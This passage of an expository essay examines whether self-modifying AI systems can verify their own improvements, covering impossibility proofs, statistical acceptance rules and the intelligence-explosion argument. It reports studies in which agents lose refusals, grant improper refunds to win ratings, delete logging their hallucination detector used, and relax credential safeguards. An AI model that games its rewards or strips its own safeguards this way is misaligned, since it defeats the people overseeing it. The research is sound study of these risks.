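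Putting a price on safety usually just moves the choice to setting that price. No market prices the harm from an attack that leaks private data, and much of that harm may fall on people who neither built nor bought the system. Someone still has to decide how much risk an extra solved task justifies. They can give reasons for the decision, but two careful people may reach different figures.

When a system serves many people, the developer also has to choose how to combine their exchange rates, which will differ. Adding up what each user would pay for a change gives more influence to those with more money. If the developer instead combines the users' rankings of the versions, Arrow's theorem applies in its original form, with people as the voters. A company could avoid the problem by keeping A, B and C available and letting each user pick, but a system that must replace itself with a single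 successor can't.

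## Whether a system can tell that a change is an improvement

Even when a purpose or a price has settled the criterion, the system still has to apply it. Its acceptance rule V must answer yes or no about each candidate, and it can go wrong by accepting a candidate that is no better or by rejecting one that is. Moser and colleagues call a rule sound if it never makes the first mistake and complete if it never makes the second:

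$$\text{sound: } V(p,q)=1 \Rightarrow J(q)>J(p) \qquad \text{complete: } J(q)>J(p) \Rightarrow V(p,q)=1$$

A rule that rejects every candidate is sound, and one that accepts every candidate is complete. Moser and colleagues prove that if a candidate can be any program, no rule that always halts is both sound and complete.

### A candidate that does the opposite of the verdict

The proof uses the simple score from earlier, under which a program scores 1 if it halts and outputs 1 on input 0, and scores 0 otherwise. The current version p outputs 0, so it scores 0. The candidate q carries a description of its own source, as a quine does, together with the code of V. On input 0 it takes two steps:

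1. It runs V on the pair (p, q).
2. It outputs 0 if V accepts q, and 1 if V rejects q.

If V accepts q, then q scores 0 and is no better than p, so V is not sound. If V rejects q, then q scores 1 and is better than p, so V is not complete. These are the only two cases, because V always halts and q therefore halts too.

V can't avoid this by running q, because q runs V, which would run q again, and so on. V has to halt, so at some point it must stop the run and answer, and q then does the opposite.

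The argument works for any score J that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, such as a success rate or an expected reward, provided that some program scores higher than another. The candidate behaves like the worse program if V accepts it and like the better one if V rejects it.

The theorem is closely related to Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about properties of the function a program computes. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property. With p fixed, "scores higher than p" is such a property, and Moser and colleagues accept that their first theorem comes close to restating Rice's. Their proof also constructs, for a given rule, a candidate on which the rule fails, which lets them extend the result from judging candidates to searching for them.

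### Searching, flipping coins and hiding the rule

A system might only need to find one improvement whenever its list of proposals contains one, without judging every candidate correctly. Rice's theorem doesn't cover this easier task, but Moser and colleagues prove that no procedure can always do it, even one that can read the code that generates the proposals.

In the proof, the list consists of one candidate q followed by infinitely many copies of p. On input 0, q runs the search procedure and outputs 0 if the procedure picks q, and 1 otherwise. If the procedure picks q, then q outputs 0 and is no better than p. If it picks a copy of p, that is no improvement either. If it reports that the list contains no improvement, it is wrong, because q then outputs 1 and is an improvement.

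Randomness doesn't help. Suppose a rule flips coins, always halts, and gives the right answer at least two-thirds of the time for every pair of programs. Because it always halts, only finitely many sequences of flips are possible for a given pair. A deterministic program could run through them all, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept whenever it is at least one half. This program would be sound and complete, which the first theorem rules out.

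Hiding the rule's code makes the self-referring candidate harder to write, but the candidate still exists, so a guarantee that covers every program is still false. Hiding the code also tends to become less effective over time, because a system that sees which of its proposals succeed can learn to predict the rule. Giving the rule a memory only changes which candidate defeats it. The theorems don't cover a rule that consults a person, because a person is not a fixed procedure that always halts, but this doesn't show that the person would judge any better.

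### Rules that demand a proof

A system can keep soundness but give up completeness by accepting a candidate only when it comes with a proof, in a reliable formal system, that it scores higher. The Gödel machine does this, using expected utility as the score J. Checking a finished proof takes finite time, so this rule always halts.

A rule that accepts only proven improvements must miss infinitely many real ones. For example, let q be a program that outputs 1 immediately. Let p be a program that searches the odd numbers for a perfect one (a number equal to the sum of its smaller divisors) and outputs 1 if it finds one. Nobody knows whether an odd perfect number exists. If none does, p runs forever and q is an improvement on it, but the rule can't accept q without a proof that none exists.

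For some pairs, no such proof is possible. A computer could list every pair that the rule would accept by generating all possible proofs in turn. But no computer can list every true improvement. For the same q, that would mean listing every program that never outputs 1 on input 0, which would solve the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve this problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop. If the rule missed only finitely many improvements, adding them to the first list would give a complete list of improvements. So the rule must miss infinitely many, although these could be programs that nobody would want to run.

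### Time limits and drift

The impossibility proofs rely on programs that can run without a time limit. Moser and colleagues therefore define a time-limited score, J_T, which is 1 if a program outputs 1 within T steps and 0 otherwise. They also limit the number of proposals and the time allowed for generating each one. A search procedure can then run the current version and every candidate for up to T steps each, and return the first candidate that scores higher than the current version. Any candidate it returns is an improvement as measured by J_T, and it always finds an improvement if the proposals within its limits include one.

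The self-referring candidate no longer causes trouble, because it runs out of time and scores 0. It has to run the whole search before it can answer, and the search takes more than T steps because it includes running candidates for T steps. The limits can differ from case to case, as long as the procedure can compute them in advance.

This guarantee covers only J_T, and repeated changes can raise J_T while lowering the true score, which is the one people care about. For example, on a set of ten tasks, the true score might count every correct answer, while J_T counts only correct answers that arrive in time. The original version answers all ten correctly but just too late. Each later version answers one more task correctly in time but gets another one wrong.

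| Version | Correct in time | Correct but late | Wrong | Time-limited score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A rule that is sound and complete for the time-limited score accepts all five changes, and the system ends up giving half as many correct answers as it did at the start. None of these versions refers to the acceptance rule, and nobody is trying to exploit it.

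Version 5 is still better for someone who has no use for late answers, but it gives five fewer correct answers to anyone who can wait. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the test with a longer time limit, which would reveal this loss. They do not say how far a system could drift if its proposals adapted to the schedule of the longer tests.

### How far the impossibility results reach

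The worst-case theorems show that for every acceptance rule, some candidate change defeats it, but they don't show how often a system will propose such a change. An edit that adds a line of advice to a prompt doesn't normally run its own acceptance rule, and a good test suite may be enough to evaluate it reliably. Moser and colleagues say their results don't rule out self-improvement, or useful acceptance rules for restricted kinds of change.

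*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues from Rice's theorem and related results that no algorithm can certify the safety of any system that can run arbitrary programs and modify itself without limit. Rice's theorem alone doesn't support this claim, because it rules out a procedure that is right about every program, but not a proof about a particular program. Suppose a self-modifying system runs inside a fixed outer program that it can't alter, and the outer program blocks every attempt to send data over a network. An engineer could prove that no data gets out over the network, however the inner system changes itself.

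A practical counterpart to the self-referring candidate is a system that learns to predict its reviewer and writes changes that the reviewer will approve whether or not they help. An acceptance rule can also fail because test results are noisy, even when nothing in the system models the rule.

### Accepting useless changes by chance

If a system tests 100 useless candidates, and each test has a 5% chance of accepting a useless one, the system will accept about five of them. The chance that it accepts none is about 0.6%.

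*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) points out that most self-modifying agents use a much weaker rule and keep any candidate whose score goes up. If a candidate is exactly as good as the current version and their results differ on ten tasks, the candidate will win more than five of those tasks about 38% of the time. The usual rule would therefore accept about 38 of 100 such candidates.

A standard statistical test can bring the rate of accepting useless candidates down to 5%, but only if someone fixes the number of tasks in advance. A system that checks the result after every task and stops as soon as it looks good will exceed that rate, because each check is another chance for a useless candidate to look good by luck. Always running the full number of tasks avoids this but wastes effort on candidates that are obviously better.

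PACE, which stands for Paired Anytime-valid Commit Evaluation, allows the system to look as often as it likes. It treats the test as a series of bets:

1. The system runs the current version and the candidate on the same tasks and ignores every task on which both succeed or both fail.
2. It starts with a stake of 1. Each time only the candidate succeeds, it multiplies the stake by 1.5. Each time only the current version succeeds, it halves the stake.
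3. It accepts the candidate as soon as the stake reaches 20, and rejects it if the tasks run out first.

For a useless candidate, wins and losses are equally likely, so the bets are fair and the average stake stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that a fair game ever multiplies the stake by 20 is at most 1 in 20, so the 5% limit holds no matter when the system stops. Eight wins in a row are enough for acceptance, but a candidate that loses the first comparison needs ten wins after it.

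ZayxShawn tested the rule on small language models from the Qwen2.5 family that edited their own instructions for solving school mathematics problems. The models had 0.5, 1.5 or 3 billion parameters. ZayxShawn used 40 problems for the acceptance rules and a separate set of 120 to measure whether each accepted change had really helped. In one setting, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction, so removing it was known to be a large improvement. In the other, no large improvement was available, but the models' answers varied at random.

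| Setting and model | Changes per run, usual rule | Share that didn't help | Changes per run, PACE | Accuracy, usual rule | Accuracy, PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted fault, 1.5B | 3.4 | 42% | 1.0 | +57 points | +57 points |
| Planted fault, 3B | 3.0 | 30% | 1.0 | +54 | +74 |
| No large gain, 0.5B | 20.7 | 82% | 0.3 | −5 | 0 |
| No large gain, 1.5B | 15.3 | 72% | 0.3 | −3 | −1 |
| No large gain, 3B | 13.3 | 100% | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |

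In every run with the planted fault, PACE accepted the one real improvement and nothing else. It also used about 18% fewer evaluations than the usual rule. The 20-point advantage with the largest model is less certain, because the usual rule's results varied widely across only five runs. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of tasks did about as well as PACE in both settings, so most of the benefit probably came from using any statistical test.

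The tradeoff is that PACE misses some real gains. When ZayxShawn planted a milder fault that lowered the score by about 18 points, PACE recovered 14 of them and the usual rule recovered all 18. On 40 problems, an improvement of a point or two would probably not reach PACE's threshold.

### Errors over a whole run

PACE limits the chance of error for each candidate separately, so 100 useless candidates could still produce about five false acceptances. It also assumes that the candidate doesn't depend on the test tasks. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) object in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* that this assumption fails when a system reuses the same tasks each round. Later candidates build on whatever did well before, including changes that merely suited those tasks, so the bets are no longer fair.

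Their rule, REUSE, tells the part of the system that writes candidates only which ones it accepted, never their scores. Candidates can then depend on the test tasks only through the history of decisions, and there are a limited number of possible histories. With eight candidates per round, a system in its tenth round that has accepted two changes could have reached that point in 2,304 ways. REUSE divides a single allowance for error among all the candidates that could arise in all possible histories. If p changes have been accepted before round t, and each round has K candidates, the share for one candidate is

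$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}K^{p+1}}$$

where α is the allowance for the whole run. With α at 5%, a candidate in the first round gets about 1 in 640, and one in the tenth-round example gets about 2 in a billion. To pass, the second would need about 30 wins without a loss. In exchange, there is at least a 95% chance that every change the system ever accepts is a real improvement, provided the test tasks are a fair sample of the tasks it will face.

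Sun and colleagues tested several rules on a language model that repeatedly adjusted a program for classifying forest types. The figures below come from 30 runs of 200 rounds each, with 2,000 test examples.

| Rule | Changes accepted per run | False acceptances in all runs | Final gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | 13.0 | 75 | 7.0 points |
| Separate 5% test for each candidate | 6.4 | 4 | 6.5 |
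| Allowance divided equally | 1.3 | 0 | 2.4 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.0 |

REUSE probably did better than equal division because it accepts changes more readily in the early rounds, when large gains are still available. But the simplest rule gained just as much accuracy despite its 75 false acceptances, so useless changes did little lasting damage in this experiment.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) found a similar pattern with language-model agents. The paper tested several rules for accepting changes on three benchmarks, each with two models. The Statistical Gödel Machine limits the chance of making even one false acceptance in a run. TRUST, the rule the paper introduces, limits the expected share of bad changes among those it accepts. TRUST can become more lenient after each acceptance, because one mistake then makes up a smaller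 share of the accepted changes.

| Rule | Accepted changes that didn't help | Real improvements accepted | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rule | 46% | 51% | 23.6 points |
| PACE | 1% | 8% | 22.4 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine (better of two versions) | 0% | 1% | 2.8 |
| TRUST | 3% | 14% | 24.8 |

PACE almost never accepted a change that wasn't an improvement, but it rejected more than nine in ten real improvements and on average finished slightly behind the usual rule, which it was meant to replace. The usual rule was less steady, though, and in one setting accuracy under it fell at some point by an average of 8.5 points from an earlier peak. Whether that matters more than the missed improvements depends on how much harm a temporary failure does, so even the choice of an error rate depends on the system's purpose.

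TRUST's formal guarantee is much looser than its results. With the settings Gao and colleagues used, it guarantees only that the expected share of accepted changes that lose 10 points or more is at most 30%. It also assumes a limit on how much reusing tasks can inflate a candidate's score, and Gao and colleagues have no method for finding the right limit from data. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) combines PACE-style tests with a shrinking share of one overall error allowance. The paper does not claim to have proved the combination safe when the system that proposes changes can exploit gaps in the statistics.

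### Weighing repairs against new faults

Agents often modify themselves in response to particular failures, and a change that repairs those failures can break something that used to work. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, give a condition under which the repairs must outweigh the damage. Let Z be the current version's failure rate, L the amount that changes on failed tasks add to the overall score, and δ a limit on the average change, up or down, on tasks that the current version already handles. Then

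$$J(q)-J(p)\ \ge\ L-(1-Z)\,\delta .$$

The coding system P solves 60% of its tasks and fails the other 40%. A candidate that solved a quarter of the failed tasks would gain 10 points overall. If its results on the tasks P already solves changed by at most 5 points on average, it would lose at most 3 points overall, because those tasks make up 60% of the total. The net gain would be at least 7 points.

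A real system has only estimates of these quantities. Cai and colleagues therefore propose a "Two-Gate" rule, which requires the estimated gain on failed tasks to reach a threshold τ and the estimated change elsewhere to stay within δ. The rule also subtracts the possible measurement errors, written ε, and requires what remains to be positive:

$$\Delta = \tau-\varepsilon_L-(1-\hat Z+\varepsilon_Z)(\delta+\varepsilon_D) > 0$$

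For P, Δ is about 3.7 points when the threshold is 10 points, the limit is 5 points and each estimate may be off by up to 2 points. Cai and colleagues prove that the chance of accepting a candidate whose true gain is below Δ is at most the chance that the measurement errors exceed their stated limits.

These guaranteed gains add up over a run. If the system accepts a change with a Δ of 3.7 points at each of five steps, and the chance of such an error is 1% at each step, there is at least a 95% chance that the total gain is 18 points or more. The steps don't have to be independent, but the system needs fresh data on its performance after each change, and the tasks it faces must stay the same.

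The guarantee applies to the measured reward, so it wouldn't prevent the drift in the ten-task example if the reward counted only answers that arrived in time. Cai and colleagues show that if the reward for each output is within a fixed amount of its true value, the average reward is within that same amount of the average true value. If that amount is 1 point, any guaranteed gain of more than 2 points is also a true gain. This result doesn't help in the ten-task example, because the reward for a late answer is wrong by the full value of the task.

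The Two-Gate rule also stops working as a system gets close to a perfect score. A version that solves 95% of its tasks has only 5 points left to gain. With δ still at 5 points, the rule subtracts 4.75 points for damage that might have occurred, which leaves 0.25 points to cover all measurement error. The rule would probably reject even a candidate that repaired every failure and broke nothing. Cai and colleagues offer a second rule that subtracts the measured damage plus a margin for error, instead of the maximum damage allowed, so it can approve some improvements that the first rule can't.

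Cai and colleagues prove that whatever rule a system uses to tell small gains from small losses, the number of test runs needed in the worst case grows at least in proportion to 1 divided by the remaining gap to a perfect score. Shrinking the gap from 10% to 1% therefore multiplies this minimum by ten.

Their own experiment had trouble long before that point. An agent wrote 288 candidate changes to the software it used for solving data-science problems. Later tests on separate tasks suggested that about a third of them met the target for improvement, although the uncertainty was large. The acceptance rule judged each candidate on 48 tasks and approved two. It rejected one candidate with an estimated gain of 14.6 points on failed tasks because the lower limit of that estimate was 3.8 points and the rule required 5. Repeated runs on the separate tasks later supported an overall gain of at least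 5.6 points for that candidate.

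## What happens to qualities the criterion leaves out

A measured gain can be real while the system gets worse in a way nobody scored. Suppose a coding agent backs up each file before editing it. The backup takes ten seconds and matters only when an edit goes wrong, and the test tasks never check recovery from a bad edit. A candidate that skips the backup finishes a few more tasks within the time limit, so it replaces the current version. This is not a statistical error, because the candidate does solve more tasks. Over many rounds, the system is likely to lose other qualities that take time and earn no points.

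A quality can also disappear when dropping it leaves the true score unchanged, because noise in the test can make the candidate without it look better. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) borrows two terms from population genetics, calling a loss "selection" if it raises the true score and "drift" if it is accepted by chance. The paper also gives an example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, which removed the logging that its own hallucination detector relied on.

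Some losses are deliberate. Someone who replaces P with C in the worked example gives up five percentage points of accuracy to save 80 seconds per task. Others may think that too much accuracy to lose, but they can see the loss and argue about the weights. If C's code were also harder to maintain and nobody had checked, there would be no decision about maintainability to argue about. The ten-task example involved an unmeasured loss of this kind, since correct late answers disappeared while the time-limited score rose.

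### Safety losses in self-evolving agents

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured safety before and after agents changed themselves to perform better. In one experiment, a coding agent worked on SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and stored a summary of the strategies it learned. In another, an optimiser spent 20 rounds rearranging an agent's workflow to raise its score on short programming problems. Shao and colleagues then asked both agents to write malicious code.

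| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After a simple remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Successful attacks | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The new workflow made three attempts at each problem and tended to pick the most detailed one. That helps with ordinary programming, but the most detailed answer to a malicious request is often the most harmful. The attempted fix was an instruction to consider safety when choosing. For the agent with a memory, it was an instruction to treat stored strategies as reference material and decide independently. Neither instruction restored the original level of safety.

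Changes to a model's weights had a similar effect. Models that trained on data they had generated themselves became less safe, even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. In one 7-billion-parameter model, later safety training raised the share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before the self-training.

Sometimes harmful behavior itself raises the score. In a customer service simulation, an agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and its rate of unsafe answers rose sharply. The customer's rating measured something the company wanted but left out the cost of the refunds.

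These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones. But they show that a system can improve on ordinary tasks while becoming much less safe, without the task score reflecting the change.

### How acceptance rules lose safeguards

So and colleagues looked at the acceptance step itself. In their main experiment, an agent keeps notes containing login details. Some tasks contain a trap, a working login that belongs to another user and isn't needed for the task. Four written safeguards discourage the agent from using it. The first labels each login with its owner, the second tells the agent to use a login only if it matches the requester's own, the third tells it to check the account after logging in, and the fourth forbids acting for anyone else.

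So and colleagues measured misuse under all 16 combinations of these safeguards and called a combination "protected" if misuse occurred in at most 5% of trap tasks. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the agent's model, either the labels or the matching rule alone was enough for protection. The full set therefore had a margin of two, meaning that at least two safeguards had to be removed before protection failed.

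In most runs, the experimenters proposed deleting one randomly chosen safeguard in each of eight generations. An acceptance rule compared the versions with and without that safeguard on 40 tasks, about four of which contained traps. If another safeguard still blocks the harm, a deletion adds misuse in at most 5% of trap tasks, so the chance of seeing any new misuse in four trap tasks is at most 19%. Rules based only on task success accepted 32 such deletions. The tasks used for those decisions included 114 with traps, and none showed new misuse.

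The table compares five rules, with six runs each. Every rule except the paired test requires the candidate to solve more tasks and meet any condition shown.

| Rule | Runs that lost protection | Average final margin | Misuse with a weaker model | Ordinary tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More tasks solved | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% | 36% |
| No new misuse in the batch | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% | 41% |
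| At most 5% misuse, none of it new, in 120 extra runs | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% | 44% |
| Still protected after losing any one safeguard | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% | 37% |
| Paired significance test on task success | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% | 39% |

Checking for misuse kept the agent safe with its current model but didn't preserve the margin. The loss mattered when So and colleagues gave the same instructions to a weaker model, Qwen3-30B. Qwen relied mainly on the ownership labels, so the other safeguards couldn't replace them as they could for DeepSeek. But Qwen solved only about 5% of ordinary tasks, and few people would choose it for this job. With two stronger models, the gap between the paired test and the looser rules was only 2.5 percentage points among versions still protected under DeepSeek.

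The paired test did well here because the safeguards barely lowered the score, so deleting one brought no real gain for the test to detect. The test is also very cautious, and would have accepted a genuine improvement of 7.5 points only 8% of the time, compared with 96% for the rule that counts solved tasks.

When safeguards are costly, a significance test is much less protective. Let g be the average gain in task success from deleting a safeguard, n the number of test tasks, and σ the standard deviation of the difference between the two versions on a single task. Approximately,

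$$P_{\text{more solved}}=\Phi(z),\qquad P_{\text{paired}}=\Phi(z-1.645),\qquad z=\frac{g\sqrt n}{\sigma}.$$

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and 1.645 is the cutoff for a 5% test. Suppose deleting a safeguard gains 5 points and the two versions' results differ on 16% of tasks, which makes σ about 0.4. With 40 tasks, the simple rule accepts the deletion about 79% of the time and the paired test about 20%. With 400 tasks, the paired test accepts it about 81% of the time. Adding tasks makes the paired test more likely to detect small gains, including those from deleting a safeguard.

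So and colleagues confirmed this in a simulated maintenance service, where one safeguard requires the agent to ask an entry's owner before deleting the entry. They made the owner unresponsive on 9 of 60 ordinary tasks, so the safeguard lowered task success by 15 percentage points. The paired test preserved protection in all six runs with 20-task batches but lost it in all six with 40-task batches.

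In a harder version of the service, where the agent had only three steps per task, it solved 30% of ordinary tasks with all four safeguards and 100% with none. Freezing the ask-first safeguard, so that the system couldn't edit it, kept all six runs protected and lowered task success by 5 points. The rule that tests the loss of each safeguard kept three of the four and lowered task success by 35 points. A builder can use these figures to decide how much task success to give up for protection.

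The planted deletions show which changes the rules accept, but they don't measure how often working systems propose such changes. In a few other runs, a language model rewrote the instructions freely to make them cheaper. It rarely deleted a whole safeguard, but seven of the ten accepted edits to safety text relaxed a check.

### Tracking more than task performance

*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring qualities outside the criterion during self-improvement. In each cycle, the system uses feedback on the model's last answer to write a prompt for a better answer. This is closer to revising answers than to rewriting code, but the monitoring could apply to either.

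Besides the quality of the answers, SAHOO tracks three things. It checks explicit constraints, such as valid Python syntax or no invented facts. It estimates the risk that quality will fall back from an earlier peak. And it calculates a Goal Drift Index, which combines four measures of how far the current answers have moved from the original ones:

$$GDI=0.38\,\Delta_{\text{meaning}}+0.29\,\Delta_{\text{distribution}}+0.21\,\Delta_{\text{structure}}+0.12\,\Delta_{\text{vocabulary}}$$

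The distribution term compares sets of answers, while the others compare single answers. Sahoo and colleagues fitted the weights to examples people had labelled as drift or no drift. The process stops if the index passes 0.44, the risk of falling back is too high, an answer satisfies none of the constraints, or quality has stopped changing.

They tested the system with Qwen3-8B on 63 tasks of each type, for up to 20 cycles.

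| Task type | Quality before | Quality after | Relative gain | Average drift index | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.672 | 0.795 | 18.3% | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 16.8% | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 3.8% | 0.354 | 170 |

Of the 170 violations, 91 were fabrications and 48 were overconfident claims. Average drift stayed below the threshold in all three groups. But Sahoo and colleagues ran no comparison without the safeguards, so the results don't show that the safeguards kept drift low. They also report two different percentages, 27.5% and 91.5%, for the same 173 of 189 tasks that settled down within the limit.

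The index measures distance from the starting point, not harm. Replacing a long wrong answer with a short correct one would raise it a lot, while changing a medicine's dose from 5 to 50 milligrams would barely move it. Sahoo and colleagues accept that if the original model is already misaligned, the index measures distance from a bad baseline.

### Better at code but less truthful

Sahoo and colleagues argue that a system that gets 10 percent better at writing code and 15 percent less truthful has not improved "in any meaningful sense". Most people would probably agree, but the figures alone don't establish it. If w is the weight on code and the rest goes to truthfulness, the overall change is

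$$10w-15(1-w)=25w-15.$$

This is negative only if w, the weight on code, is below 0.6. With equal weights, the system is 2.5 points worse. With a weight of 0.7 on code, it is 2.5 points better. That weight might suit a company that tests every program strictly and ignores the accompanying explanation. The claim therefore holds only if a 1% change in truthfulness matters more than two-thirds as much as a 1% change in coding.

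Whether a change counts as an improvement can also depend on whether we measure successes or errors. Suppose the system's success rate on coding tasks rises from 50% to 55%, while its share of truthful answers falls from 90% to 76.5%. Those are relative changes of +10% and −15%, but coding failures have fallen by 10% and false answers have risen by 135%. Someone who weights percentage changes in errors would call the system worse unless coding had more than about 93% of the weight.

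Requiring dominance would also support the claim, but it would rule out even a system that became only 0.1% less truthful. A minimum standard of truthfulness would fit the example better because it could allow a tiny loss and forbid a large one, though someone has to set the minimum.

SAHOO measures quality separately on coding and truthfulness tasks, but doesn't test whether improving at one makes the model worse at the other.

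### Letting the evaluator change

If a criterion leaves something out, the obvious response is to revise it. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that revises its evaluators while it searches for better agents. The system extends the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search. Each candidate contains agents that do tasks and evaluators that judge the results. For example, one agent writes scientific papers while another learns to review them.

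The search runs in periods called epochs:

1. During an epoch, one frozen evaluator scores every agent's work.
2. Meanwhile, the search produces rival evaluators and tests them on an "anchor", a fixed set of examples with labels from people or objective tests. For paper reviewing, the labels are real decisions to accept or reject.
3. At the end of the epoch, a rival replaces the frozen evaluator only if it has a higher score on the anchor. A tie leaves the old one in place.
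4. After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator. It rescores earlier agents only when the search returns to them.

If Q is an evaluator's true score on the anchor and each estimate is within η of it, then

$$Q(\text{new})\ge Q(\text{old})-2\eta.$$

With estimates accurate to 3 points, a replacement can therefore be at most 6 points worse than the evaluator it replaces.

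The table compares the best agents from this search with those from a search whose evaluators stayed fixed.

| Task | Fixed evaluators | Evolving evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, 28 programming tasks | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Polyglot, 166 programming tasks | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Papers accepted by four automated reviewers | 21.8% | 40.5% |
| Olympiad proofs, average mark out of 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 |

The programming gains amount to two tasks on DeepSWE and three on Polyglot. On DeepSWE, the evolving reviewer's verdicts probably contributed little. Iacob and colleagues report that every reviewer before the last accepted nearly all patches, whether or not they worked, and that the search had found its best coder long before the last reviewer took over. Improvements to the code shared by the coder and reviewer may explain more of the gain.

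The gain in paper writing is larger. It doesn't depend on the extra search behind the 40.5% figure, since a writer found with about the same amount of search as the fixed-evaluator one reached 38.8%. One of the four reviewers came from the evolving system itself, but acceptance by the other three still rose from about 26% to 44%. No human experts judged the papers, so the result shows that the writer got better at satisfying automated reviewers. The proof result is weaker, because without the system's own grader on the panel, its prover scored 4.03, slightly below the 4.08 of a prover designed by people.

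### The case for revising the criterion, and the case against

The main argument for revising the test is that a system can reach the top score on a fixed one, and the score then can't distinguish a good change from a useless one. In a separate experiment, Iacob and colleagues kept the paper reviewer fixed, and by the end it accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers. The fixed reviewer agreed with the human decisions on 78% of the anchor papers, while the reviewer from the full system agreed on 95%, though with a margin of error of about 10 points.

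Revising the evaluator can also correct a known fault. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. In the evolving system, Iacob and colleagues therefore rewarded reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The new reviewer accepted 32% of human-written papers and about 30% of AI-written ones. Its accuracy on human-written papers was 80%, down from 84% for the reviewer it replaced. The researchers measured and reported this loss of accuracy, so they accepted it deliberately.

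The argument against revising the criterion is that scores given under different criteria can't be compared. The writer finished with an acceptance rate of 100% in the fixed-reviewer experiment and about 90% with the full system. The second writer isn't necessarily worse, because a different reviewer judged its papers. For the same reason, Iacob and colleagues choose the best writer separately in each epoch and then compare writers using one fixed panel.

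A system that can change its own standard might also choose an easier one, as the hedonistic agent did when it replaced its utility function. The anchor guards against this, since leniency doesn't raise a reviewer's score unless its verdicts match the labels better. But the anchor then becomes the fixed criterion. If its labels are biased, evaluators can inherit the bias, and if it leaves out a quality, a higher anchor score doesn't show that evaluators have learned to judge that quality. Adding the reward for rejecting AI-written papers reduces the anchor's influence. Iacob and colleagues had to choose the weights, and they gave half of a reviewer's score to accepting good human papers and a quarter each to rejecting bad human papers and rejecting AI-written ones.

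Running both versions on both tests allows some comparisons, but it may not show which version is better overall. Suppose the old version scores 80% on the old test and 50% on the new one, while its successor scores 76% and 65%. Each version is better on one test, so the builder needs a reason to trust one test more than the other. If the old test gave full marks to papers with invented results, and the builder had wanted sound papers all along, that would be a reason to trust the new one.

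## Whether arguments for runaway self-improvement need a single scale

When two tests rank an old and a new version in opposite orders, a builder can still choose between the versions by asking what the system is for. But runaway self-improvement is the prediction that a long series of self-modifications would carry a system far beyond human intelligence, whatever its purpose. That prediction seems to require one scale on which each version ranks above the last.

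### Good's argument step by step

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, discusses a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is far better than any person at every intellectual activity.
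2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines can design better ones still, and so on.
5. So there will be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good doesn't state the fourth step, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that his argument implies it.

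The first three steps don't need a single scale. The machine is better than people at every intellectual activity, including design, so it ranks above them however those activities are weighted. In step 4, "better" has to mean better at designing machines, because a machine that was better at proving theorems but worse at design could end the series. In step 5, "better" has to cover intellectual activities in general, because otherwise people would fall behind only at machine design. The argument therefore requires each new generation of machines to be better in both senses.

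Step 4 also requires that a machine better at design than people can design one more intelligent than itself. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) argues that such a machine can design one more intelligent than any that people can design. Since people designed that machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself.

The argument for runaway self-improvement assumes that any two machines can be ranked. Suppose people build a machine U, and U designs V, which is better at mathematics than anything people could build but worse than U at design. People could not have built V, but V is not better than U overall.

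Chalmers begins by assuming that some measure gives every system an intelligence value. He also assumes a "proportionality thesis" that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can design one that is 10% more intelligent than itself, the 49th machine in the series will be more than 100 times as intelligent as the original designer. If the gains are instead 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

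### Whether intelligence and design skill are the same quantity

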